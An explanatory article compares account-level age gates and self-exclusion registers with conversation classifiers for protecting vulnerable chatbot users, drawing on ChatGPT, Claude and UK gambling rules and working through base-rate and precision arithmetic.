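# Protecting vulnerable users: account-level gates compared with conversation classifiers

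## Two places to put a safeguard: the account and the conversation

Online services protect vulnerable users in two main ways. A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most people to come to harm on the service because of age, illness, addiction or a passing crisis. The first way is a *user-level gate*, a rule that restricts what an account or person may do because of who they are, or who the service believes they are. Examples include age limits on social media and registers that keep problem gamblers off betting sites. The second way is to monitor what all users write and do, and step in when something looks dangerous, for example by showing a helpline number during a chatbot conversation. A service can do this with a *conversation classifier*, a model that reads messages or conversations and flags those that show a defined risk. Many services use both gates and classifiers.

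Suppose a 15-year-old girl and a 40-year-old man each tell the same chatbot, on the same evening, that they feel hopeless.

If the service has only a gate and has the girl's age right, her account was already in a restricted mode before she typed anything. On ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), that mode reduces exposure to depictions of self-harm, to romantic and violent roleplay, and to content that promotes unhealthy dieting. These limits stay the same whatever she writes. The gate doesn't protect the man, who has an adult account, or the girl if she entered a false birth year and the service accepted it.

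If the service has only a classifier, the two messages get similar scores because their wording is similar, so either both people see a helpline or neither does. The girl's false birth year no longer matters, and the man is no longer overlooked. But her age plays no part in the reply, and it probably should. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbot replies, many participants said that a good response often depends on age and cultural context, and most wanted the chatbot to ask questions before assuming anything. One participant noted that young people often understate what is happening to them to protect themselves, and back away once someone labels it "abuse" or "neglect". A reply that suits the man could therefore make the girl back away.

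### What separates the two designs

Four properties tell a gate from a classifier.

| Property | User-level gate | Conversation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the judgement | An account, or the person behind it | A message or a conversation |
| Signals | Birth date, identity document, face, account history, an entry on a register | The words of the message and of those before it |
| Duration | Often months or years: until a birthday, a successful appeal or the end of an exclusion | One message or one conversation, sometimes a limited time beyond it |
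| Usual action | Block the account, or restrict content and features | Show help, refuse or change a reply, send the case to a human reviewer, alert a relative or friend |

People most easily overlook how long a safeguard lasts. In 2025, OpenAI began switching emotional conversations to a more careful model. Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said the switch happened message by message and was temporary, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). By contrast, an adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can stay in the teen version until he proves his age or the age prediction changes.

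That difference partly explains why the usual actions differ too. A service can show a helpline banner on thin evidence because an unneeded one takes only a few seconds to read, whereas a gate can shut someone out altogether. Anthropic, for example, admits only adults to its chatbot Claude and, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*, disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor until the holder passes an age check. In severe cases, however, a classifier's flag can lead to a message to a parent or, in rare emergencies, a call to the police, neither of which can be undone.

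### How a gate finds out who someone is

Asking users their age is the weakest way to learn it. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms since December 2025, and its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, told the platforms beforehand that self-declared age alone was not enough (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). Firmer methods fall under *age assurance*, which covers any method of establishing age and takes three forms.

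*Age verification* calculates a person's age from a verified date of birth in a document or record. The hard part is making sure that the document is genuine, still valid, and presented by the person it describes. The check need not reveal much about that person. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard on age assurance, describes a digital wallet that proves its owner is over 18 without disclosing the birth date.

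*Age estimation* uses a physical feature, usually the face. The user takes a selfie and a model returns a likely age. The user doesn't have to show a document, but the estimate has a margin of error, which matters most for people close to the age limit.

*Age prediction* infers a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, what hours the user is active, and which topics come up. The user doesn't have to do anything and may not notice.

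Terms for age-checking methods vary between publications, which can mislead anyone comparing accuracy figures. The Australian Government's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) uses "age inference" for what OpenAI calls age prediction. ISO reserves "inference" for methods based on verified facts that indirectly imply an age, and classifies the analysis of social media data or email habits as estimation.

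Services often chain the methods, which ISO calls successive validation. ChatGPT starts with age prediction, which requires no effort from users, and offers a selfie or identity check to adults who think it has misclassified them. Most adults therefore never show a document, and those who do are disproportionately people whose habits resemble a teenager's.

*Self-exclusion* is a gate that people request for themselves. Gamstop, the British scheme for online gambling, has over half a million users. When someone asks to be barred, Gamstop checks their identity and adds them to a register. Every licensed online operator has to take part. Operators check the register whenever anyone tries to use an account, and turn away anyone listed. The minimum term is six months, one year or five years, and nobody can cancel during it. According to Gamstop's *Corporate history*, the bar then stays until the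 person asks for its removal. The scheme's weak point is identity matching. The Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, urges people in *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP* to keep their details up to date because the scheme only works by matching what they entered.

### How a classifier turns a message into an action

A text classifier is usually a language model, often a small one, that developers have trained or instructed to recognise one kind of content. Anthropic runs several at once on Claude, each to detect a particular type of violation. The classifier takes in the latest message, normally with some of the conversation before it, and produces a score, which might run from 0 to 1. The service acts if that score is above a set level, called a *threshold*. It can set several thresholds, so a modest score might bring up a banner and a high one might send the conversation to a human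 reviewer.

A conversation classifier's score measures how closely text fits a definition of risk, not the probability that the writer will come to harm. The score may be low for someone in great danger who writes very little, or high for someone in no danger who is writing a murder mystery. Considering earlier messages helps, because a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something quite different after signs of distress, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out.

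A classifier's designers choose what it should flag. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier for Claude flags possible suicidal thoughts and also fiction centred on suicide. A novelist who sees the helpline banner may find it irrelevant, even though the classifier is working as intended.

### The vocabulary of error

The same terms describe the mistakes made by gates and classifiers. Both are meant to identify a particular group, such as minors or conversations in which someone is at risk of suicide. The *base rate* is the share of all users or conversations that belong to that group. A *false positive* is a user or conversation that the system flags by mistake, such as the 30-year-old in the teen version. A *false negative* is one that the system should have flagged but missed, such as the 15-year-old with an adult account.

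*Recall* is the share of true cases that the detector finds. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. A detector can do very well on one and badly on the other. One that flagged every conversation on the service would have perfect recall, but its precision would be no better than the base rate. Accuracy, which ISO defines as the percentage of results that are correct, is a poor measure when true cases are rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right nearly every time.

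In age checks, the meaning of "false positive" and "false negative" depends on what the check tests for. A child mistaken for an adult is a false negative if the check tests whether someone is under 18, but a false positive if it tests whether someone is over 18. Readers can therefore easily confuse the two kinds of error in published error rates.

Lowering the threshold helps the detector find more true cases but also produces more false ones, so where to set it depends on which error is worse. For its age gate, OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would use the under-18 version whenever it was not confident of someone's age, which protects some teenagers but wrongly restricts some adults. British gambling companies tended to err the other way. According to the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), many relied on deposit or loss limits so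 high, compared with what most people can spend on leisure, that they failed to spot customers in trouble early enough.

### Lasting and passing vulnerability

The Gambling Commission says in its guidance that a vulnerable situation "can be permanent, temporary or intermittent". The choice between a gate and a classifier depends largely on this.

Childhood lasts for years, and addiction can too, so it can be worth taking a few minutes to establish either one once and record it on the account. A date of birth shows when childhood ends, while addiction has no fixed end date. But age is only a rough guide to who is at risk. The Australian government justifies its age limit on the ground that 16-year-olds are "generally" past the most vulnerable stage of adolescence, which allows for many who are not. The Gambling Commission considers people aged 18 to 24 vulnerable to gambling harm as a group,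 but they all pass an age gate set at 18.

A crisis can end before an account-level label is updated to reflect it. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) measured how long periods of elevated suicidal thinking last. For 42 days, 105 adults with a history of suicidal thoughts used a phone app to rate their current desire and intent to kill themselves from zero to ten, as the Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023) describes. When prompts were as far apart as in earlier studies, a period of severe suicidal desire appeared to last 9.5 hours on average. With much more frequent prompts, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. Elevated intent did not last as long as elevated desire.

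The participants were all adults with a history of such thoughts, so the figures may not hold for teenagers or for a first crisis. They still give a rough idea of how short an episode can be. An account label refreshed once a week would miss most episodes this short, and one that lasted six months would remain long after they ended. A classifier that reads each message as it arrives could flag an episode while it is happening, but the response to the flag also has to be quick. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert a friend or relative whom an adult user has named in advance, after a human reviewer has looked at the conversation. The company aims to finish that review in under an hour, which could still take up much of an average episode.

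Lasting and temporary vulnerability often occur in the same person. The adults in the study always had their history, but their periods of danger came and went. Gambling addiction can be similar, with an urge at two in the morning adding to a problem that has lasted years. Self-exclusion handles this well because people sign up on a calm day and cannot cancel on a bad night. But it depends on their recognising the problem beforehand, and someone in a first crisis has had no reason to sign up.

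### Where the designs overlap

British gambling companies have to monitor play for signs of harm, much as a conversation classifier would, though the monitoring is mostly based on behaviour instead of words. The licence condition, set out in the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, requires them to track seven kinds of indicator, including spending, time spent gambling and changes in how customers use tools like deposit limits. Some indicators do involve words, such as an angry complaint about losing. The company combines the signals, flags customers who seem at risk and responds in proportion. It starts with something like a pop-up message and, if nothing else works, closes the account, so the monitoring can end in an account-level gate.

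The same condition requires companies to compare the number of customers they contact with the published base rate of problem gambling, and the number should be at least in line with that rate. A company that contacts far too few customers will fail this comparison, but one that contacts enough will pass even if they are the wrong customers.

Age prediction mixes the two designs more thoroughly, because it uses a classifier to operate a gate. Its model scores patterns of use, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* includes the general topics a user talks about among the signals. This is technically close to a distress classifier, but the result attaches to the account, so it applies to conversations about homework and cooking as well as the ones that raised suspicion. Similarly, a user who tells Claude that she is 14 can lose her account because of that one sentence, once a reviewer has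 confirmed it.

Conversation classifiers can also become more like account-level safeguards. ChatGPT now keeps what OpenAI calls safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, so that it can consider them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. The longer such notes last, and the more they change what a person may do, the closer they come to an account-level gate that the person did not apply for and that will not lift when they reach a certain age.

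## What chatbot companies have built

Most public information about chatbot safeguards comes from the companies themselves, in launch posts, help pages and policy documents. These are good evidence of how a company intends a safeguard to work and what it has promised its users, but weak evidence of how well the safeguard works. OpenAI makes this distinction in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which describes its principles for under-18s as intended behaviour.

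The documents also go out of date and don't always agree. When OpenAI announced its trusted contact feature in May 2026, it said it might alert the contact after a worrying conversation about self-harm. The current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, mentions only suicide. Someone who self-harms without wanting to die seems to fit the announcement but not the help page.

Many of the most important facts are missing. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written by Torney and Radesky for the family media organisation Common Sense Media, lists questions OpenAI left unanswered when it launched its teen mode in August 2026: how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one.

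### An account's path through ChatGPT

Suppose the 15-year-old girl from the earlier example signs up for ChatGPT, which is open to people aged 13 and over. If she gives her real date of birth, OpenAI automatically puts her in ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of the ordinary product.

If she claims to be 19, the main barrier to an adult account is age prediction. OpenAI considers the user's stated age along with the signals already described, such as active hours and topics. Neither its launch post nor its current help page gives the weight of each signal, and many teenagers' habits would fit plenty of adults. A maths teacher who plans lessons in the evening, for example, might have much the same hours and topics as her students.

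A new account is presumably the hardest to judge because it has almost no history. If OpenAI strictly applied its rule of defaulting to the teen version when unsure, every new adult user would start with that version. The company doesn't explain how much information it needs before it treats a user as an adult. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says people can also use ChatGPT without signing in, in which case there is no account history.

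OpenAI can repeat the age prediction later, which can move someone into the teen mode after months of using the adult version. They then get an email and a prompt to verify their age, but they can ignore both and continue with the restrictions in place.

Besides the limits on self-harm content, roleplay and dieting described earlier, the teen mode reduces graphic violence and viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The mode has no advertisements, and it adds reminders to take breaks and to check photos for private information before uploading them. If a user seems to be avoiding homework, ChatGPT can suggest working through it step by step. An adult placed in this mode by mistake will probably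 find some of these measures patronising.

To remove the restrictions, he must verify his age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, not the image or the document, and deletes what he uploaded within seven days. If he passes, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on his account. This prevents him from being misclassified again, but age prediction would also miss a child who later took over the account.

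According to OpenAI's help page, age verification is available only to some accounts, and a fault in the mobile apps shows the option to people who cannot use it. If an updated prediction moves an adult into the teen mode, they can verify their age at any time, according to the same page.

A teenager leaves the mode when a verified date of birth shows that she has turned 18, or when OpenAI otherwise decides that she is an adult. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, this turns off the teen protections, ends any link with a parent's account and stops safety alerts to that parent. If OpenAI wrongly decides that a 16-year-old is 18, she loses all three at once. The parent still gets a notice that the link has ended, which gives the family a chance to spot the mistake.

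### A message's path through ChatGPT

Now suppose the 40-year-old man writes that he feels hopeless and has been thinking about suicide. OpenAI trains the model that answers him to recognise distress, refuse to give instructions for self-harm and point people to a local helpline. The company also runs separate detection systems. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools OpenAI uses to find signs of harmful activity. The company accepts some false positives from these systems to get useful recall, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

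Detection can change which model replies. In September 2025, OpenAI had a router that chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's stated reason was that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests. By late October, it reported that it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. ChatGPT's default model has changed since then, so the routing may now work differently.

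All the steps so far are automatic and involve only the man and ChatGPT. Telling another person is a bigger step, and the man's age and earlier choices matter again. OpenAI has one system for teenagers and another for adults.

| | Parental notifications | Trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's or guardian's | Adults aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) who have named someone |
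| How it starts | The parent or the teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts | The user invites one adult, who has a week to accept |
| What can prompt an alert | A serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or a ban for conversations about violence | A conversation about suicide that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Human review | Before every alert about self-harm or eating; the process for bans may differ | Before every alert |
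| What the recipient learns | The type of concern, with no transcript | That suicide came up in a worrying way, with no transcript |
| Who can end it | Either person; the parent gets a notice if the teenager unlinks | Either person |

If a user has named a trusted contact, ChatGPT warns him before anyone reviews the conversation. It tells him that it may notify his contact, encourages him to get in touch himself and suggests ways to begin. OpenAI says it will not send the conversation to a reviewer or notify the contact if he doesn't see this warning. Warning him respects his choice and might prompt him to call his contact, but it could also make him stop typing or play down what he said. OpenAI's page on parental controls describes no similar warning for teenagers.

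If the man never named a contact, OpenAI has no friend or relative to alert, and he gets only the careful reply and the helpline. People who feel they have nobody to name are among the most likely to be in this position.

The parental system depends on a link that a teenager can refuse or later undo. Torney and Radesky argue, mainly from experience with social media, that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. The system also depends on the age gate. If the 15-year-old has passed as 19, her account has no parental link, so even a perfect classifier could not alert her mother. She could name a trusted contact, but she would have to think of it before the crisis.

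OpenAI knows parents will get some false alarms. When it launched the alerts, it said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would rather alert a parent when there is no real danger than stay silent when there is. It was also still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

The process is different for threats to other people. Trained staff assess the flagged conversation in context and decide whether the user has broken the rules or may commit violence. They can close the account and any others the user has, and try to stop the user from opening new ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, and a case can meet its criteria even if the user never states a target, a method or a time. Since July 2026 it has also alerted parents when it bans a teenager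 whose account is linked to theirs for violent activity. It says the alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of the news or general anger.

### What ChatGPT carries into the next conversation

A detector that handles each conversation separately can miss warning signs that are spread across several. For example, someone might tell ChatGPT on Monday that he doesn't see the point of going on, then open a new chat on Wednesday and ask about the dose of a common medicine. Wednesday's question looks harmless without the context of Monday's conversation.

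The safety summaries described earlier, which OpenAI announced in May 2026, are meant to fill this gap. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT might respond to one by withholding some details, trying to calm the situation or steering the person towards help. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. The announcement doesn't give that period in days or weeks.

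The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may try similar methods for biological and cyber risks. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries made ChatGPT's replies safer. They are separate from the memory feature that personalises replies, and turning memory off does not disable safety features that use this kind of context. This makes sense for safety, because otherwise a person planning to hurt someone could erase the warning signs with one setting. But it also means that OpenAI may keep a note about a user's crisis for a while even if the user has turned memory off.

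### How other companies divide the work

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so it has no teen mode. Users must confirm that they are 18 or over when they sign up. In a post from late 2025, Anthropic said that its classifiers could flag users who said in conversation that they were under 18, and that it was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor.

The crisis banner on Claude is a purer example of a conversation classifier than anything in ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from Claude triggers it. The banner links to helplines and a tool for making a safety plan, and users can dismiss it. Once shown, it does not reappear for about two hours. Neither the helplines nor the provider of the safety plan tool receives the user's conversations.

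According to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the detection also covers fiction about suicide and people asking how to help someone else. The company says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That is reasonable for a banner but would be much less reasonable for an alert to a relative, which the protocol doesn't include.

Anthropic's two safeguards can conflict. A 15-year-old who mentions her age while describing suicidal thoughts could trigger both. The banner would offer her a helpline, and the age system could then close the account she was using to talk about those thoughts. An adults-only rule avoids the need to design a chatbot for teenagers, but some teenagers will still get in, and the service has to treat them as adults until it finds that they have broken the rule.

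In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. They could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making stories and videos. Removing open-ended chat avoids the need to judge each teenager's conversation, but it makes age assurance more important, because a teenager who passes as an adult gets the full product.

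Meta took a similar step in January 2026, announcing that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension covered people who had given a teenage birth date and people Meta suspected were teenagers based on its age prediction. These users could still use Meta's general AI assistant. In July 2025, Google announced a measure tied to the account that people use across its services. It said it would begin estimating the ages of some American users from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watched, and apply its protections for minors to those it judged to be under 18.

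### Ways of combining gates and classifiers

Most commonly, the user's age determines the policy, and a classifier or the chatbot itself enforces it. For example, ChatGPT has to recognise romantic roleplay in the same way whoever is typing, but its response depends on the account. Under OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a short comparison of the company's rules for adults and teenagers, the model should weigh safety against autonomy for adults, while teenagers get extra safeguards. Alerts about disordered eating also depend on the account, since they go only to parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's.

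Combining age prediction with a conversation detector spares adults from rules written for children, but a teenager gets the intended protection only if both work. Suppose age prediction recognised 80% of teenagers and the detector caught 80% of their dangerous conversations. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, only 64% of those conversations would get the response designed for teenagers. Some of the other 36% would still get basic protection, because a teenager with an adult account could still be shown a helpline. This is a good reason to give everyone the basic crisis response and keep only the extra measures behind the age gate.

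A service could also keep the same policy for all ages but set a lower threshold for teenagers. It might show a helpline to an adult whose message scores 0.7 and to a teenager whose message scores 0.5. This would help young people who understate what is happening to them, but teenagers would get more false alarms, as would adults mistaken for teenagers. OpenAI is willing to alert parents on uncertain evidence, which is consistent with a lower threshold for teenagers. But its descriptions of the alerts give no scores for either group, so outsiders cannot tell whether it does this.

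Repeated flags can build up a record of risk on an account. OpenAI's reviewers consider patterns of behaviour over time when they assess possible violence, and ChatGPT uses safety summaries in a similar way for self-harm. A record can reveal a danger that grows slowly, even if no single message crosses the threshold. It can also accumulate mistakes. A crime writer who sets off the same detector every week will look worse after ten weeks, even though the tenth flag is no better evidence than the first. Human review helps if the reviewer can see that all ten flags came from the same novel.

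Finally, a service can ask for proof of age only when someone requests something risky. In 2020, Google announced that some people in Europe who try to watch an age-restricted YouTube video would have to show an identity document or a credit card. Most users never have to prove their age under this approach, but those who do must identify themselves just when they have asked for something they may prefer to keep private.

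That may be an acceptable tradeoff for sexual content, because an adult who objects can go without it. It would be a poor way to handle a message about suicide, because the person may well leave before finding an identity card. ChatGPT has a much weaker version of this link. It uses the topics someone raises to help predict their age, and if the prediction changes, it may invite them to verify their age. They can decline and keep talking.

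## What the arithmetic of rare events implies for each design

Companies publish few error rates for their safeguards, but a hypothetical service with plausible rates can show how differently gates and classifiers behave. Most of the difference comes from the base rates, because minors make up a sizeable share of a chatbot's users and people in a suicidal crisis make up a tiny share.

### One million users

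A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users, an age gate to find minors, and a conversation classifier to find people with suicidal plans or intent.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are minors | 10% | Rounded from a reported figure |
| Minors the gate misses | 12% | Reported |
| Adults the gate wrongly restricts | 5% | Assumed |
| Users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week | 0.15% | Reported |
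| The classifier's recall | 90% | Assumed |
| The classifier's false-positive rate (the share of all other users it flags) | 1% | Assumed |

The reported figures for the gate come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's age detection at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, which would be a tenth of a service with a billion users. The 0.15% is OpenAI's own estimate from October 2025, which the company called an initial analysis and warned might change materially. The estimate leaves out anyone in danger who doesn't write about it.

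The gate puts 88,000 of the 100,000 minors in teen mode and misses the other 12,000. It also puts 45,000 of the 900,000 adults in teen mode. Its precision is therefore 66%, meaning that 88,000 of the 133,000 people in teen mode are minors.

Only 1,500 of the 1,000,000 users are in crisis. The classifier flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Its precision is 12%, so about seven in eight of the people it flags are not in crisis.

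Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flag is correct:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the rule to make the effect of rarity easier to see. Dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a detector is to flag a true case than any other case. The gate's ratio is 17.6 and the classifier's is 90, so the classifier separates its target group from everyone else about five times better. But users in crisis are much rarer than minors, so the classifier's flag raises the odds that a user is in crisis only from 1:666 to about 1:7, while the gate's flag raises the odds that a user is a minor from 1:9 to about 2:1.

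For half its flags to be correct, the classifier would need a likelihood ratio of 666. At 90% recall, this means it could wrongly flag at most about one in 740 users. Pollanen studies the tools American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, and those tools have likelihood ratios of only about 2 to 6.

The assumed 1% false-positive rate is realistic. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs several of them. In a random sample of 600 conversations, their automated judge flagged all six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five of the other 594 (0.8%). True cases made up 1% of the sample, so the judge's precision was 55%. At a base rate of 0.15%, the same error rates would give a precision of 15%.

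OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimates, comparing its detection to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a population of one million, a test with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 99 of the 100 sick people and 9,999 healthy people.

Rarity also makes the base rate hard to measure. Counting the classifier's flags would give an estimate of 11,335 people in crisis, more than seven times the true figure. Possible signs of psychosis or mania are even rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed them, and if a classifier with the same error rates looked for these signs, only 6% of its flags would be correct. A California law quoted in *Beyond the Flag* (2026) may produce better figures. It requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring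 suicidal ideation, and annual reporting begins in July 2027.

### Whom each design reaches

The gate's 66% precision is for finding minors, not people in crisis. If the risk of a crisis were the same at every age, only 150 of the 1,500 people in crisis would be minors, so even a perfect teen gate would reach just 10% of the 1,500. The gate in the example would reach 132 of those minors, plus about 68 adults in crisis whom it had restricted by mistake. The classifier would flag 1,350 of the 1,500, across all ages.

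The gate covers more of the people in crisis if minors face a higher risk than adults. If minors' crisis rate were twice the average for all users, a perfect gate would reach 20% of the people in crisis. It would reach half only if minors' rate were five times the average, which is nine times the adult rate.

Age is a crude predictor of suicide risk, but much better predictors also miss many of the people at risk. The review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* describes a study of people who had visited mental health specialists. The 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 43% of suicide attempts over the following 90 days, so more than half of the attempts were among everyone else. Similarly, the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny found in 1983 that more than half of suicides occurred among patients classed as low risk, according to *Pokorny's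 complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017).

Coverage is very different for harms that depend on age. A rule against romantic roleplay with children is meant to protect only minors, so the example's gate covers 88% of the people the rule is for. The gate also works before the user types anything, whereas a classifier cannot help a child who never mentions what is wrong.

### How errors add up

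When a gate wrongly restricts an adult, the error affects every conversation that person has. Suppose 100 adults have 50 conversations each, and the gate wrongly restricts five of the adults. All 250 of their conversations take place in the teen mode, while the other 95 people are unaffected.

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of conversations would produce only 50 false flags among the same 100 adults, but it would spread them over more people. If the conversations were independent, each person would have a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of having no false flags in 50 conversations, so about 39% of people would have at least one.

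Repetition also gives a classifier more chances to find someone. Suppose it catches 60% of risky conversations, and a person at risk has three of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing all three would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, so the classifier would find about 94% of such people. A gate doesn't get these extra chances unless the service repeats the age check. A 15-year-old with an adult account has little reason to report the error, while a wrongly restricted adult can usually fix it with a selfie.

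The effect of an error rate therefore depends on whether it applies to messages, conversations or people. The 1% in the worked example is the share of users wrongly flagged in a week. If it were the share of conversations, and each user had ten independent conversations a week, the classifier would wrongly flag nearly 10% of users. Its precision would fall from 12% to just over 1%, even if it still found 90% of the people in crisis. OpenAI's estimates also depend on the unit. The company found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent in 0.05% of messages, a third of its figure for users, even though the figure for users counted only explicit signs.

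### Errors cluster in the same people

One person's conversations are not really independent, because people have habits. A crime writer, for example, might set off the same detector every week. Chatbots can also handle fiction poorly. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes handle creative writing and roleplay about suicide poorly.

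Suppose 2% of users write things that the classifier wrongly flags in 30% of their conversations, and everyone else has a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. The average false-positive rate is still 1%. After 50 conversations each, only about 20% of users have had a false flag, compared with 39% if everyone had the same 1% rate. The 2% with the high rate have had about 15 each, which is 60% of all false flags.

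Missed cases also cluster by person. In the extreme case, a classifier might always detect distress in the way 60% of people express it and never in the way the other 40% do. Checking three conversations per person would then identify no more people than checking one. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had explained a private code of shapes and colours, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed it, and would presumably have missed it every time.

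A fault elsewhere in the system can have the same effect. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute reports in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating produced no parental alerts across more than a dozen newly linked accounts. If each account had independently had a 60% chance of producing an alert, all twelve out of twelve would fail only about once in 60,000 attempts, so a common cause is far more likely. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked. Such a delay would prevent alerts from every conversation on a new account, though the testers said some accounts had been linked for long enough.

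A mistake in one of ChatGPT's safety summaries could also affect several later replies. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

Repeated flags add less evidence when their errors are correlated. In the worked example, a flagged person has a 12% chance of being in crisis. A second flag with the same error rates would raise that to 92% if its errors were independent of the first flag's, but would add nothing if the same novel caused both.

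### Using age to interpret a flag

Even if a gate reaches few of the people in crisis, knowing a user's age can help a service interpret a classifier's flag. The service can use age to set a prior, which is its estimate of the probability that the user is in crisis before it considers the message.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.30% of minors are in crisis in a given week, twice the average for all users. The 100,000 minors then include 300 in crisis. The same classifier flags 270 of them and 997 other minors, so its precision for minors is 21%. Its precision for adults falls slightly, to 11%. The classifier flags the same number of people as before, but the service now knows that a flag on a minor is about twice as likely to be correct as a flag on an adult.

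In practice, the service can identify only which accounts the gate has put in teen mode, and a third of those belong to adults. Precision among the teen-mode accounts would be 18%, which is still better than 12%. An imperfect age prediction can therefore be useful here even when it is too unreliable to justify locking someone out.

The service could use this advantage to set a lower threshold for teenagers. If it accepted 12% precision for them too, it could let their false-positive rate rise from 1% to 2% and probably catch some teenagers it would otherwise miss. But if teenagers' slang and dark jokes already cause false positives twice as often as adults' messages do, the advantage is already gone at the current threshold.

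Pollanen constructs an example in which two groups have the same base rate of 3% and the same recall, but false-positive rates of 1.1% and 14.8%. Precision is 64% for the first group and 11% for the second. In real data from Broward County, Florida, a court risk tool wrongly flagged 4.9% of white defendants and 14.2% of Black defendants as likely to commit violence. A service that uses age as a prior should therefore measure false positives separately for teenagers and adults.

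### How sure a service should be before it acts

Whether 12% precision is good enough depends on what happens after the flag. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives a rule for deciding. If a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds of cancer at 20% are 1 to 4. In general, acting is worthwhile when the odds of a true case exceed the harm of acting needlessly divided by the harm of failing to act.

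The harms in this table are assumptions, and people will disagree about them, but they show how much the answer can vary.

| Action | Harm of one needless action, if one missed case counts as 100 | Lowest probability that justifies acting |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline banner | 1 | 1% |
| Alert a relative | 20 | 17% |
| Call the police | 100 | 50% |

With these values, the service should show a banner to everyone the classifier flags. The 9,985 needless banners do about as much harm as missing 100 people in crisis, but the service reaches 1,350 people who are in crisis. Calling the police about everyone flagged would be much worse than not calling them at all.

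An alert to a relative falls in between, and the user's age could change the decision. Precision is 11% among adults, below the 17% needed, and 18% among accounts in the teen mode, just above it. The same flag might therefore justify telling the 15-year-old's mother but not the 40-year-old's brother. These results depend on the assumed harms, however. A needless alert does less harm if the man chose the contact himself, and far more if the girl is afraid of her mother.

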